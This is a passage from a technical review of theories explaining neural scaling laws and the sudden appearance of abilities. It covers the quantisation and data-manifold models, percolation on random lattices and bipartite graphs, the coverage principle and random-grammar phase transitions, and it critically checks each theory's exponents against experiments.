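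Quanta may also explain how abilities could appear suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly. An ability that needs a single quantum should appear at the scale where the network learns it, and an ability that needs many should improve gradually. Michaud and colleagues looked at individual text-prediction problems and found that predictions on most of them improved smoothly with scale, while a few improved abruptly.

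### One function on a curved surface

Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, instead assume that data lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. For example, photographs of one object under changing light and from changing angles have thousands of pixels but vary in only a few ways. Suppose the manifold has $d$ dimensions and the network divides it into $N$ cells with sides of length $s$, so that $N = s^{-d}$. If the network gives one constant answer per cell, its error is proportional to $s$ and its squared error to $s^2$, which is $N^{-2/d}$. A ReLU network can fit a sloping piece in each cell, which reduces the error to about $s^2$ and the squared error to $s^4$, or $N^{-4/d}$. When $d = 8$, halving $s$ requires 256 times as many cells and reduces the squared error by a factor of 16.

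This predicts that the exponent for model size is about $4/d$ whatever the architecture. An exponent of 0.5, measured in image classification, implies a manifold with 8 dimensions, and an early measurement of 0.076 for language models implies about 53. Sharma and Kaplan checked the prediction by estimating the dimension separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in a trained network's last hidden layer. The two estimates of the dimension agreed in experiments where one network learned to imitate another, a setup that let them vary the dimension. For language models, the separate estimates were too uncertain to give more than a lower bound.

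The theory is hard to apply to text because, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* points out, sequences of discrete symbols have no obvious manifold. That paper obtains scaling laws by training on random walks.

### A lattice of possible inputs

In Brill's model, every possible input is a point on a grid with $d$ axes, one for each independent way inputs can vary. The same network may have to write a sonnet, a computer program or a chess move, depending on the input, so each point $x$ has its own function $f_x$, and the correct output at that point is $f_x(x)$. Two neighbouring points have a bond if swapping their functions would change neither output. Suppose point 2's function doubles its input and point 3's function adds 2. Both give 4 at point 2, but at point 3 doubling gives 6 and adding 2 gives 5, so the two points have no bond.

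Points joined by a chain of bonds form a cluster, and each cluster is a subtask with effectively one function to learn. A network can generalise from some points in a cluster to the others, but it can only memorise the answer at a point without bonds.

Percolation theory applies if the bonds are random. Brill argues that they are effectively random for a general-purpose learner, because the structure of the task comes from the outside world and the input format is an arbitrary choice unrelated to it. Brill excludes tasks whose format already carries the relevant information, such as the modular addition used in experiments on grokking.

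The assumption that bonds are independent is questionable even for photographs. If slightly brightening a picture of a dog does not change the answer, slightly brightening a nearly identical picture probably does not either, so neighbouring bonds are correlated. These correlations can change the sizes and shapes of clusters, and the predicted exponents depend on both.

### From cluster sizes to an exponent

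With 100 axes, each point has 200 neighbours. Paths through such a large space almost never meet again, so clusters look like trees. As in a random graph, the threshold is reached when each point has an average of one onward link. Each point has 199 possible onward links, so $p_c = 1/199$.

*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) reviews why the number of clusters of size $s$ falls as $s^{-5/2}$ at the threshold. Below the threshold, the average size of the cluster around a random point grows as $1/(p_c-p)$. It is about 10 when $p$ is 90 per cent of $p_c$ and about 100 at 99 per cent. Clusters much larger than $1/(p_c-p)^2$ are exponentially rare. If the number of clusters below that cut-off falls as $s^{-\tau}$, the average size grows as $(p_c-p)^{-2(3-\tau)}$, which matches $1/(p_c-p)$ only if $\tau = 5/2$.

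The fractal dimension of 4 follows from a similar argument. A path of $l$ steps along a cluster behaves like a random walk, so it covers a distance $R$ proportional to $\sqrt{l}$. Typical paths in a cluster of $s$ points have length proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, so $s \sim R^4$.

To get a scaling law, Brill ranks the clusters by size. A cluster with $s$ points contributes $s$ possible test questions, so learning its function lowers the loss in proportion to $s$. A random point lies in a cluster of size $s$ with probability proportional to $s \times s^{-5/2} = s^{-3/2}$, and in a cluster of at least that size with probability proportional to $s^{-1/2}$. Brill takes a cluster's rank $k$ to be proportional to this last quantity, so

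$$k \sim s^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad s \sim k^{-2}$$

Comparing $k^{-2}$ with the $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of the quantisation model gives $\alpha = 1$. Michaud and colleagues had to assume a power law with an unknown exponent, but Brill derives both the power law and its exponent.

But the ranking step appears to be wrong. A cluster's rank $k$ is the number of clusters at least as large, which falls with cluster size as $s^{-3/2}$, while $s^{-1/2}$ is the share of points in those clusters. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) also derives the $s^{-3/2}$ formula, which gives $s \sim k^{-2/3}$. If the largest cluster has 64,000 points, the eighth largest then has about 16,000, not the 1,000 implied by using $s^{-1/2}$ as the rank.

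The difference matters because the sum of the sizes $k^{-2/3}$ grows without limit as more clusters are included, so most points lie in small clusters. In a lattice with a million clusters, learning the thousand largest would remove only about a tenth of the loss, and the formula would give a negative $\alpha$.

Brill's exponent does hold for a collection of clusters grown around randomly chosen points, because the chance of picking a cluster is then proportional to its size. A dataset might arise this way, but the lattice model does not imply that it does.

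### Many clusters or one

Once $\alpha$ is fixed at 1, the predictions depend on how hard it is to learn the function within a cluster. Brill uses the manifold theory for this, with the cluster's fractal dimension $D$ as the manifold's dimension. The loss within a cluster falls with exponent $c/D$, where $c$ is 2 for a method that predicts a constant in each cell and 4 for a ReLU network.

| Bond probability | What limits learning | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
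|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the threshold | The number of clusters learned, if $c/D$ is large | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha/(1+\alpha) = 1/2$ |
| At or below the threshold | Accuracy within each cluster, if $c/D$ is small | $c/D$ | $c/D$ |
| Above the threshold | Accuracy within one dominant cluster | $c/D$ | $c/D$ |

At the threshold, $D = 4$, so a ReLU network has $c/D = 1$. Its data scaling is therefore in the quantisation regime, with an exponent of one half, and its size scaling is on the border between the two theories.

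Above the threshold, one cluster contains most of the data, and its dimension rises from 4 towards $d$ as more bonds appear. With $d = 100$, the exponent for a ReLU network drops to 0.04, so halving the loss takes about 33 million times more data. Far below the threshold, almost every point is isolated and there is nothing to generalise from. Brill suggests that real datasets lie close to the threshold because people choose to work on problems that are useful and feasible. The model has no mechanism that moves $p$ towards $p_c$.

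In the quantisation model a network learns quanta one after another, but in the combined model it learns many clusters at once and keeps refining the large ones as it grows. Brill works out how an ideal network would divide its capacity so that moving a little from one cluster to another would not help. If $c/D = 1$, the cluster of rank 8 gets an eighth as much capacity as the largest, and clusters beyond a certain rank get none. An ability that depends on a single cluster might therefore improve smoothly, which weakens the quantisation model's explanation of sudden abilities.

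### The test with nearest neighbours

Brill tested the predictions on simulated clusters. Each dataset contained 316 clusters of 300 to 30 million points, each grown from a starting point on a tree that approximates a lattice with $d = 100$. Brill chose 316 because, under the $s^{-1/2}$ law, a cluster that reaches 300 points has a 1 in 316 chance of passing 30 million. The value to be predicted at each point was its parent's value plus a random number, and Brill rescaled the values so that every cluster had the same average and spread.

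Brill used nearest-neighbour regression instead of a neural network. This method predicts the value at a new point by taking the value at the closest training point and shrinking it towards the average if that point is far away. Its predictions are constant around each training point, so $c = 2$ and $c/D = 1/2$. The number of training points stands for both model size and dataset size. In the experiment on model size, Brill divided the points among clusters according to the optimal rule, and in the experiment on data, each cluster got a share proportional to its size.

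The loss closely followed the predicted curves over 50 repetitions with different random datasets. In a separate check, Brill tried 2,000 random ways of dividing a capacity of 500, and the best ones lay near the predicted optimum.

The predicted curve for data is not quite a straight line on logarithmic axes. With $\alpha = 1$ and $c/D = 1/2$ the two limits on learning are equally strong, which adds a logarithm:

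$$L \approx \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \mathcal{D}\right)\mathcal{D}^{-1/2}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the number of training examples. The measured slope would be about 0.41 at 10,000 examples and 0.44 at a million, so someone fitting a plain power law to this system would underestimate the exponent of one half.

The agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than the closeness of the curves suggests. Brill gave the regression method each point's cluster and the number of steps between any two points, both of which a neural network has to discover from the inputs. Brill also fitted a scale factor for each cluster, between 1 and about 20, to convert training points into effective capacity. The cluster sizes followed $k^{-2}$ by construction, because the simulation grew each cluster from a random point. The test confirms the calculation of how the losses of many clusters combine given those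 sizes, but it does not show that real data have such clusters or that neural networks learn them in the predicted way.

### Comparison with language models

Brill compared the theory with the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues measured for the Chinchilla language models in 2022, and with the 2024 reanalysis of the same data.

| Exponent | Brill's prediction | Hoffmann and colleagues | Reanalysis |
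|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Model size | Between 0.387 and 1 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Halving the excess loss takes four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, 6.5 times as much with 0.37, and 12 times as much with 0.28. Brill interprets the gap as a sign that language models could learn more efficiently from data. This makes the prediction hard to refute, because any measured exponent below 0.5 can be attributed to inefficient learning. An exponent above 0.5 would not be conclusive either, since Brill allows that choosing training examples deliberately rather than at random might beat the predicted power law.

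The prediction for model size is a range because the theory is stated in terms of degrees of freedom, the independent quantities a network can adjust to fit its data, while experimenters count weights. The two can differ a lot, since a network with one very narrow layer has little capacity however many weights its other layers have. If degrees of freedom are proportional to the number of weights, as some theory suggests for infinitely wide networks, the predicted exponent is 1, nearly three times the measured one. If they are proportional to width, the prediction is much lower, because engineers add layers as they widen a network. In the Chinchilla family, ten times more weights came with only about 2.4 times more width, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.387, close to the measured values. Choosing the second option because it fits would not test the theory, which needs an independent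 way to measure capacity.

The quantisation model can be compared with the same numbers without fixing $\alpha$. If capacity is proportional to the number of weights, a size exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of $0.35/1.35$, or about 0.26. That is close to the original 0.28 but well below the reanalysed 0.37 (stated uncertainty 0.02). The comparison is imperfect because the derivation describes repeated training on a fixed dataset, whereas large language models are trained on most of their text about once.

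More recent measurements have not moved towards 0.5. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fitted the training curves of four models from Pythia, a public family of language models, and found that loss falls as a power of training time, with exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. They measured time as the sum of the step sizes, which they argue is roughly proportional to the amount of data when a model sees its text once. They also showed that results from Chinchilla and another family, Farseer, agree with exponents of exactly 1/3 for both model size and dataset size. In those fits they fixed the exponents and adjusted only the coefficients, so the fits show that 1/3 is compatible with the data but do not measure the exponents.

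Liu and Gore also offer a rival explanation, in which the data affect the coefficients but not the exponents. The time exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, because of how the gradients shrink as the right predictions become nearly certain. Another part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to width, because the network has to store more features than it has dimensions and they interfere with each other. A third part falls in inverse proportion to depth, as layers average out each other's errors. At the best ratio of width to depth, the number of weights grows as the cube of the width, which gives the size exponent of 1/3.

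Brill's theory also predicts that loss is inversely proportional to width if capacity is proportional to width, so finding that relationship in real models would not show which explanation is right. A more informative test would be to change the distribution of cluster sizes in an artificial dataset and train the same networks on it. Brill's theory predicts that the exponents should change, whereas Liu and Gore's predicts that they should not.

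The two kinds of theory may apply at different stages of training. Liu and Gore note that the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, which starts from the statistics of language, gives data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19. These match the exponents early in training, when the predicted probabilities are still spread out. The steeper slope near 1/3 appears later. Brill's value of 0.5 doesn't match either stage.

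### Neural networks on a single cluster

Brill suggested training neural networks on percolation data, and a small follow-up project began with the simplest case, a single cluster at the threshold. A single cluster tests only the exponent $c/D$, not the distribution of cluster sizes. The project placed the cluster in ordinary space, with each point one random step from its parent. Nearest-neighbour regression gave an exponent of 0.49, compared with the predicted 0.5, regardless of the dimension of the space.

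The theory predicts an exponent of 1 for ReLU networks, but two attempts gave about 0.7 and 0.5, despite an extensive search for good training settings. The project then tried different functions for generating the labels. Deeper random networks produced the expected slope, but only between roughly 100 and 200 training points. Sums of smooth waves produced it between 1,000 and 10,000 points but not beyond.

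It is unclear what went wrong. The networks may have been badly trained, or the functions may have been too simple, since the theory assumes a function that varies in every direction along the cluster. The project also tried to confirm that the cluster had dimension 4, but different estimators disagreed, and the one Sharma and Kaplan had relied on did not give 4. That is a problem for measuring the dimension of real data, which is not known in advance.

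### What features a network should learn

If data form clusters, a network trained on them should develop features that reflect those clusters. In the random-lattice account, Brill divides these features into three types. Context features identify the cluster an input belongs to and, at finer levels, its subcluster. Component features are coordinates within a cluster, which the network needs to compute the cluster's function. Surface features capture regularities in the input format, such as common phrases a language model has memorised.

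How many of each type a network needs depends on the bond probability:

| Bond probability | Context features | Component features |
|---|---|---|
| Near or below the threshold | Many | Many |
| Slightly above the threshold | Few | Few |
| Far above the threshold | None | Many |

Brill relates this to sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity as a combination of a few active features drawn from a large set. They should work best on data near or below the threshold, where most clusters are irrelevant to any given input. Enlarging a sparse autoencoder often splits a broad feature into several narrower ones, as would happen if clusters were made of subclusters. Researchers have also found units in language models that respond to French text, code written in Go or patent documents, and these look like context features.

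These findings were already known, and other hierarchical pictures of data would explain them as well. A more distinctive prediction is that component features should come in groups of four dimensions, because the clusters have a fractal dimension of 4. The best-known multidimensional features in language models instead represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on a circle. Brill notes the contrast and suggests that these features may reflect arithmetic, to which the theory does not apply. The theory also gives no way to measure $p$ for a real dataset, so nobody can yet use the table to predict what a particular network will contain.

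### Synthetic datasets

Researchers who build tools for interpreting networks need data whose true features they know. Brill and Carlson used the percolation model to generate such datasets. Their algorithm sets the cluster sizes by adding points one at a time. Each new point starts its own cluster with probability 1/3, and otherwise joins an existing cluster chosen with probability proportional to its size. For large clusters, the resulting sizes follow a power law with exponent 5/2.

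Within each cluster, the generator joins the points one bond at a time in random order. Whenever a bond merges two groups, the generator adds a hidden variable shared by all points in the merged group. Each point also has its own variable, such as $z_a$ for point a. If the first bond joins points a and b, adding the variable $u$, and the second joins c to them, adding $v$, the value to be predicted is $(v + u + z_a)/\sqrt{3}$ at point a and $(v + z_c)/\sqrt{2}$ at point c. The generator then places the points in a 100-dimensional space by random steps, so that linked points end up close together.

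Brill and Carlson trained residual ReLU networks on a single cluster of 200,000 points and on a dataset with many clusters. They compared the networks with a linear method and with a nearest-neighbour method that used the full dataset to estimate the best achievable score.

| Share of variation explained | One cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear method | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.94 | 0.86 |
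| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The networks learned the task about as well as could be expected. To test whether they represented the hidden variables, Brill and Carlson trained linear probes, simple models that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the variables more accurately from this activity than from the raw inputs. The advantage was smaller for variables shared by a large part of a cluster, perhaps because the large branch a point belongs to can already be inferred from its position.

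The probes did about equally well at every depth, so Brill and Carlson found no progression from broad variables in the early layers to finer ones later that would follow the hierarchy in the data. The same was true when they probed for running totals of the variables instead of single ones. A probe shows only that the information is present. Brill and Carlson say researchers would have to intervene on the activity to learn whether the network uses it.

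In the many-cluster experiment, Brill and Carlson generated 2 million points but dropped every cluster with fewer than 500, so that each remaining cluster had enough examples for training and testing. By their formula, clusters of at least 500 contain only about 6 per cent of all points. The experiment therefore left out the long tail of small clusters, which matters most for the scaling laws. They also trained one network on each dataset and did not vary its size or the amount of data, so the results provide no evidence about the scaling exponents.

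The generator now makes such an experiment possible, and it could also be used to test whether sparse autoencoders split features on data with a known hierarchy. So far it produces only numerical inputs with a single number to predict. It also leaves out composition, the way wholes are made of parts, as sentences are made of words. Brill and Carlson suggest that clusters above the threshold, which contain loops, might represent concepts that overlap in this way.

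## Connected concepts and the sudden appearance of abilities

In Brill's model the clusters exist before training begins. Percolation could also happen during training, as a network sees more facts that link concepts. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* to explain why some abilities appear suddenly. They use the term "emergence" only when performance on several tasks jumps at the same time, and the jumps coincide with the network learning a general regularity in its data.

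### A small artificial language

To control the regularities, they invented a language. A random grammar produces a sentence pattern, such as "adjective, subject, adverb, verb, preposition, object", and a program fills in the words. The vocabulary includes 900 entities (the subjects and objects) and 18,000 properties, split evenly into ten classes. An entity can appear only with properties of its own class, just as a person can be stoic but a telephone cannot. The training text pairs each entity with only 270 of the 1,800 properties its class allows, or 15 per cent. The other pairings are correct but never appear, so a network that accepts them must have inferred them.

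The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It trained for up to 100,000 steps on 128 new sentences at a time. In 80 per cent of cases the task was to write any valid sentence, and the rest were split equally between putting scrambled words back in order and writing a sentence around given words. Learning went through three phases:

| Phase | Time | What the network learned | Effect on the other tasks |
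|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | First 100 steps or so | To write grammatical sentences | More words in the right place when unscrambling |
| Verbs | About 1,000 steps | Which subjects and objects go with each verb | Both jumped shortly afterwards |
| Descriptions | About 10,000 steps | Which descriptive properties fit an entity | Both began a slower rise, after a slight delay |

Until the third phase, the network's descriptions were right slightly more than 10 per cent of the time, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Accuracy then grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training time and reached 30 to 35 per cent.

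Lubana and colleagues argue that memorised pairings cannot explain this. A batch contains about 32 descriptive sentences, so 10,000 steps supply about 320,000. If the network needs to see a pairing four times to memorise it, it can have memorised at most 80,000 of the 1.62 million correct pairings, or 5 per cent. Lucky guesses on the rest would raise its score to about 15 per cent, and their most generous estimate is 20 per cent. This limit rises with more training, but even a network that had memorised every pairing in the text would score only about 24 per cent.

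This calculation assumes that someone else chooses the pairing. When the network writes its own sentence, it chooses the property and could score well by repeating pairings it has memorised. The probabilities it assigns to ready-made sentences are better evidence. The preprint version, *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), reports these in an appendix. The network assigned almost as high a probability to sentences with any correct pairing as to sentences with pairings from the training text, even though 85 per cent of correct pairings never appeared in that text. Sentences with wrong pairings became much less likely, although part of that change may come from their verbs.

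### Inferring unseen pairings

Suppose a network has read that a man can walk, that a man can be tall and that a lawyer can be tall. It has never read that a lawyer can walk, but the shared property suggests that men and lawyers belong to the same class. In a graph that links each entity to the properties it has appeared with, a path runs from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "walk". No path connects "telephone" to "walk". Lubana and colleagues assume that the network can infer a pairing when a path connects the entity to the property.

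They write the seen pairings as a matrix $D$, with a row for each entity, a column for each property, and a 1 for each pairing seen. An entry of

$$T^{(n)} = (DD^\top)^n D$$

is non-zero exactly when a path of at most $2n+1$ links joins the entity to the property. The pairing of "lawyer" and "walk" appears at $n=1$.

A graph of this kind, whose links run only between two separate sets of nodes, is called bipartite. To find its threshold, start at an entity and count outwards. If each possible pairing has appeared with probability $p$, an entity has about $p|K|$ links, where $|K|$ is the number of properties. Each of those properties links to about $p|E|$ other entities, where $|E|$ is the number of entities. Two steps therefore lead to $p^2|E||K|$ entities on average, and a giant component appears when this number exceeds one:

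$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}}$$

*Two-mode geometry controls multiscale organization in bipartite systems* (2026) gives an easier-to-remember form of the same condition, in which the average number of links per entity times the average number of links per property equals one.

One class has 90 × 1,800 = 162,000 possible pairings, and the threshold is the square root of that, about 402 links. Each entity then has 4.5 links on average and each property 0.22. An ordinary random graph with the same 1,890 nodes would need 945 links, so the lopsided shape makes connection easier. Above the threshold, the shares of entities and properties in the giant component, $S_E$ and $S_K$, solve a two-sided version of the earlier equation for random graphs,

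$$S_E = 1 - e^{-k_E S_K}, \qquad S_K = 1 - e^{-k_K S_E}$$

where $k_E$ and $k_K$ are the average numbers of links per entity and per property.

| Links seen in one class | Entities in the giant component | Properties in it | Pairings that a path joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 402 (threshold) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 604 | 79% | 23% | 18% |
| 805 | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 4,025 | 100% | 89% | 89% |

At twice the threshold, a network that had seen 0.5 per cent of the pairings could infer a third of them. The giant component grows continuously from zero, so the theory predicts a bend in the learning curve, and the third phase looks like such a bend.

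### Testing the exponent

Ten classes need ten times 402.5 links, or about 4,025, which is also $\sqrt{900 \times 18{,}000}$. The number of classes cancels out, so the transition should come after a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{|E||K|}$.

Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, $|K|$, from 14,800 to 38,800. According to the theory, the transition should come 1.6 times later with 38,800 properties than with 14,800. When they divided training time by $|K|^{0.5}$, the curves for different languages bent at the same place for sentences the network wrote freely. This held for both the accuracy of descriptions and the probability of correct properties. As expected, the number of properties had no effect on when the network learned grammar and verbs.

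Unscrambling descriptive sentences did not fit the theory's prediction. The curves lined up with an exponent of 1.5, which means a 4.2-fold delay over the same range, and fitting the transition points directly gave 1.4. With 1,800 entities the exponent was 2.0. The theory does not explain these values. However, scores based on how highly the network ranked the correct properties while unscrambling bent at times roughly proportional to $|K|^{0.5}$. The network may therefore learn the classes when the theory predicts but need much longer to use them in this task.

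The test covers only half of the formula, because each comparison varied only the number of properties. The group repeated the sweep with 1,800 entities and with two classes but analysed each set of curves separately, so they did not test whether doubling the entities delays the transition by a factor of 1.4 or whether the number of classes has no effect.

The timing is a bigger problem. At 32 descriptive sentences per step, the network has seen 4,025 pairings after about 126 steps, but descriptions improve only after about 10,000. By then it has seen roughly 18,000 pairings in each class, 44 times the threshold. Requiring four sightings of each pairing, as in the memorisation estimate, moves the threshold to about 7,000 steps, close to the observed time. But it also changes the exponent. The number of pairings seen at least $R$ times grows roughly as the $R$-th power of training time while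 repeats are rare, which makes the transition time proportional to

$$\left(|E||K|\right)^{1-\frac{1}{2R}}$$

The exponent is 0.5 for $R=1$ and nearly 0.9 for $R=4$. The theory can match either the observed exponent or the observed time, but not both, unless something else delays the network after the links are in place.

### Are the jumps real?

An ability can seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score it. If an answer has ten words and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent, with most of the gain near the end. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this explains many reports of emergence in language models. When they replotted published jumps with continuous measures, most became smooth, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025)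 recounts. Schaeffer and his colleagues accepted that some jumps might be genuine.

Lubana and colleagues reply that the loss, a continuous measure, also drops suddenly in their experiments. They add that Schaeffer's group assumed each word's loss falls as a power law, whereas only the average over many words does. They also object that a smooth measure can miss what matters. If the answer to 10 + 11 is scored digit by digit, 22 and 11 score the same because each has one wrong digit, although 22 is much closer to 21.

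Other evidence points to some genuine jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Performance rose sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level, whether the score was accuracy, the probability of the right choice, or the squared error of the predicted probabilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks trained on addition from different random starts split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, even under a continuous score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises a criterion that counts a jump only if the total gain is 100 times the median gain between successive model sizes. Four successively larger models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fail it, with a ratio of 8.5.

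*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), which also treats grokking as percolation, argues that only examining those mechanisms can settle whether a new ability has appeared.

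This dispute affects the three learning phases differently. The evidence for a sudden change is weakest in the phase that percolation is supposed to explain, when the network learns descriptions. The drop in loss is small in that phase, and the change in per-word accuracy is visible only on a magnified plot. The loss drops most clearly when the network learns grammar and verbs, which the percolation model does not cover.

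### Swapping equivalent fragments

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a rival account that also relies on paths through a graph, but the nodes are whole questions. In the three-word question "Ana, mother, birthplace", the first two words identify a person, Berta, and the third asks something about her. If "Carlo, aunt" is also Berta, the two fragments are interchangeable in every question. A learner that has seen them give the same answers with some third words can infer the answer to "Ana, mother, employer" from the answer to "Carlo, aunt, employer". The coverage of a training set is every question that a chain of such swaps can reach from a training question. The paper claims that a network relying only on this kind of pattern matching cannot generalise reliably outside the coverage.

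Each swap needs evidence, and $k$ denotes the number of shared contexts in which the two fragments must have given the same answer. In Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, the group proved that, if $n$ is the number of different words, the number of training examples for complete generalisation grows as

$$N \sim n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

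apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 when one shared context is enough, 2.25 when two are needed, and it approaches 2.5 for large $k$. The requirement is therefore at least quadratic.

They tested this with random tables of answers, so that networks could not exploit any other pattern. The number of examples their transformers needed grew as the vocabulary size to the power of 2.26, so doubling the vocabulary required 4.8 times as many examples. The exponent stayed between 2.13 and 2.28 as the number of weights rose from 68 million to 1.5 billion, and it was 2.00 for Mamba, a different type of network. With a vocabulary of 50 words, 5,000 examples were enough to put every test question within the coverage at $k=1$, but the transformers generalised only at about 20,000, and the change was abrupt. Answers became reliable sooner for questions with more supporting evidence, and stayed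 at chance for questions outside the coverage.

The percolation model resembles coverage with $k=1$, because two entities that share one property in Lubana's language are like two fragments that share one context. The two models also require the same fraction of all possible data, $1/n$. With $n$ entities and $n$ properties, the percolation threshold is $n$ links out of $n^2$ pairings, and the coverage bound at $k=1$ is $n^2$ examples out of $n^3$ questions. In both models, requiring more evidence raises the exponent of $n$ by up to one half.

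Percolation predicts when many pairings become inferable at once, while the coverage bound predicts when all of them are inferable. Coverage also predicts that a network will first learn the unseen cases with the most shared contexts, which Chang and colleagues confirmed. Lubana and colleagues could test this in their language by sorting unseen pairings by the number of properties their entities share.

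Chang and colleagues also found a task where connection is not enough for full generalisation. If the second word affects the answer both directly and through the person, two fragments that identify the same person are interchangeable only if their second words match. Transformers failed to generalise fully on this task under the same training conditions, even with nearly every possible question in the training data. Training them to write out the intermediate step improved their accuracy but did not remove the problem. It also reduced the exponent for three-step questions from 2.58 to 1.76.

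*From Approximation to Emergence* proposes a broader version of the percolation idea, in which an ability appears when the regularities a model has learned link up into a giant component. Applying this idea to an ordinary language model requires knowing what those regularities are. Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for them in Pythia's saved training checkpoints. The theory would then have to predict when an ability appears in those checkpoints.

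### How many look-ups a question needs

A giant component might also matter after training, when a model looks up facts it does not know. *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible* (Blum, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) represents the world as a graph of entities linked by facts, and the model knows part of this graph. Answering a question means finding a path between two entities, such as from "Alice" through "pizza" to "Italian food". Each look-up returns a random neighbour of an entity the model queries.

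If the model's known facts form a giant component that contains a share $\gamma$ of every entity's true neighbours, each look-up lands in it with probability at least $\gamma$. The model has to connect both ends of the question to the component, which takes about $2/\gamma$ look-ups on average, regardless of the size of the graph. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 2.2 look-ups. For random graphs, $\gamma$ is the giant component's share of all entities, given by the equation in the introduction to percolation, with $z$ as the average number of known facts per entity. The theorem guarantees only a third of that share, which raises the average from 2.2 to 6.7 look-ups.

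If the known facts form only small clusters, the number of look-ups grows roughly as the square root of the number of entities, even when the shortest path is short. Searches from the two ends must meet by chance, much as in the birthday problem, where about 23 people are enough for two of them to probably share one of 365 birthdays. Among a million entities, this takes on the order of a thousand look-ups.

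How the facts a model knows are connected can matter more than how many it knows. Suppose 1,000 entities form two stars, each with a central entity linked by facts to 499 others, and one more fact links an outer entity of one star to an outer entity of the other. A model that knows only the other 998 facts needs hundreds of look-ups to find this one, because nothing it knows indicates which two outer entities are linked.

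Blum and colleagues ran no experiments. Their square-root bound for random graphs allows a more powerful kind of look-up but contains logarithmic factors. On a sparse graph with a million entities, the square root is 1,000 and the cube of the logarithm is about 2,600, so the bound may be uninformative at realistic sizes. They also acknowledge that real search tools return similar documents, not random neighbours. The section on reasoning as a random walk covers how model size affects questions with several steps.

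### Phase transitions in random grammars

Language itself may have phase transitions, even without a neural network. In *Random Language Model*, DeGiuli (2018) studied grammars with $N$ hidden symbols, which stand for units such as noun phrases. Each hidden symbol either splits into two hidden symbols or becomes a word, and every possible split has a random weight. When the temperature $\epsilon$ is high, all splits are about equally likely and the text is noise. As $\epsilon$ falls, the weights vary more, until a few splits dominate and the text has structure.

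The change looked like a phase transition, and *Emergence of order in random languages* (2019) found that replica symmetry must break in the ordered phase. Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021), in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*, showed that the change is gradual for any fixed number of symbols. In their simulations, the temperature at which the change was steepest fell towards zero as $N$ grew.

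Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026), in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, found the transitions by letting $N$ grow and $\epsilon$ shrink together, with $x = \epsilon \log N$ fixed. They used the Random Energy Model, the simplest spin glass, in which every configuration has an independent random energy. At low temperature, only the few configurations with the lowest energies determine its behaviour. In the grammar, the weight of a split is $e^X$, where $X$ is normally distributed with variance $1/(2\epsilon)$. The largest of $N^m$ values of $X$ is about $\sqrt{m\log N/\epsilon}$.

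A sum of $N^m$ weights varies little from grammar to grammar only if the draws reach the values that dominate the average of the squared weight, which lie near $X = 1/\epsilon$. This requires $x > 1/m$. The average of the weight itself depends on values near $1/(2\epsilon)$, so the total stays close to its expected value down to $x = 1/(4m)$. These conditions give three transitions:

| Value of $x$ | What the sum runs over | What happens below it |
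|---|---|---|
| 1 | $N$ possible parents ($m=1$) | Neighbouring symbols become correlated |
| 1/2 | $N^2$ combinations of parent and other child ($m=2$) | Some symbols become more common than others |
| 1/8 | $N^2$ possible splits of one symbol ($m=2$) | A few splits dominate, and the text becomes structured |

The result is compatible with Nakaishi and Hukushima's, because the transitions become sharp only as $N$ goes to infinity, where the critical temperature, $1/(8\log N)$, goes to zero. Nakaishi and Hukushima had suggested that a transition would need a grammar whose rules depend on context. Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, found one in such a grammar, but Giorlandino and colleagues show that a transition does not require such rules.

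Giorlandino and colleagues compare the theory with real language in two ways. In natural text, the number of different words grows roughly as the square root of the text's length, and the theory gives an exponent of about 0.54 at $x = 1/8$, which suggests that languages lie near that transition. They also fit the theory to the language model OLMo 2, whose uncertainty about the next word declines as the context gets longer. The theory predicts that this uncertainty declines extremely slowly, as the logarithm of a logarithm, and the fit is close for contexts longer than about 130 word fragments.

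The fit has two adjustable constants, and many slowly falling curves would match such a gradual decline. The two comparisons also conflict. One fitted constant, $N\sqrt{8x}$, is about 2.2. If language lies at $x = 1/8$, the grammar would have only about two hidden symbols. With a more plausible thousand symbols, $x$ would be about $6 \times 10^{-7}$, far from the transition. The theory also describes grammars, not learners, so it does not predict when a network in training would acquire an ability.

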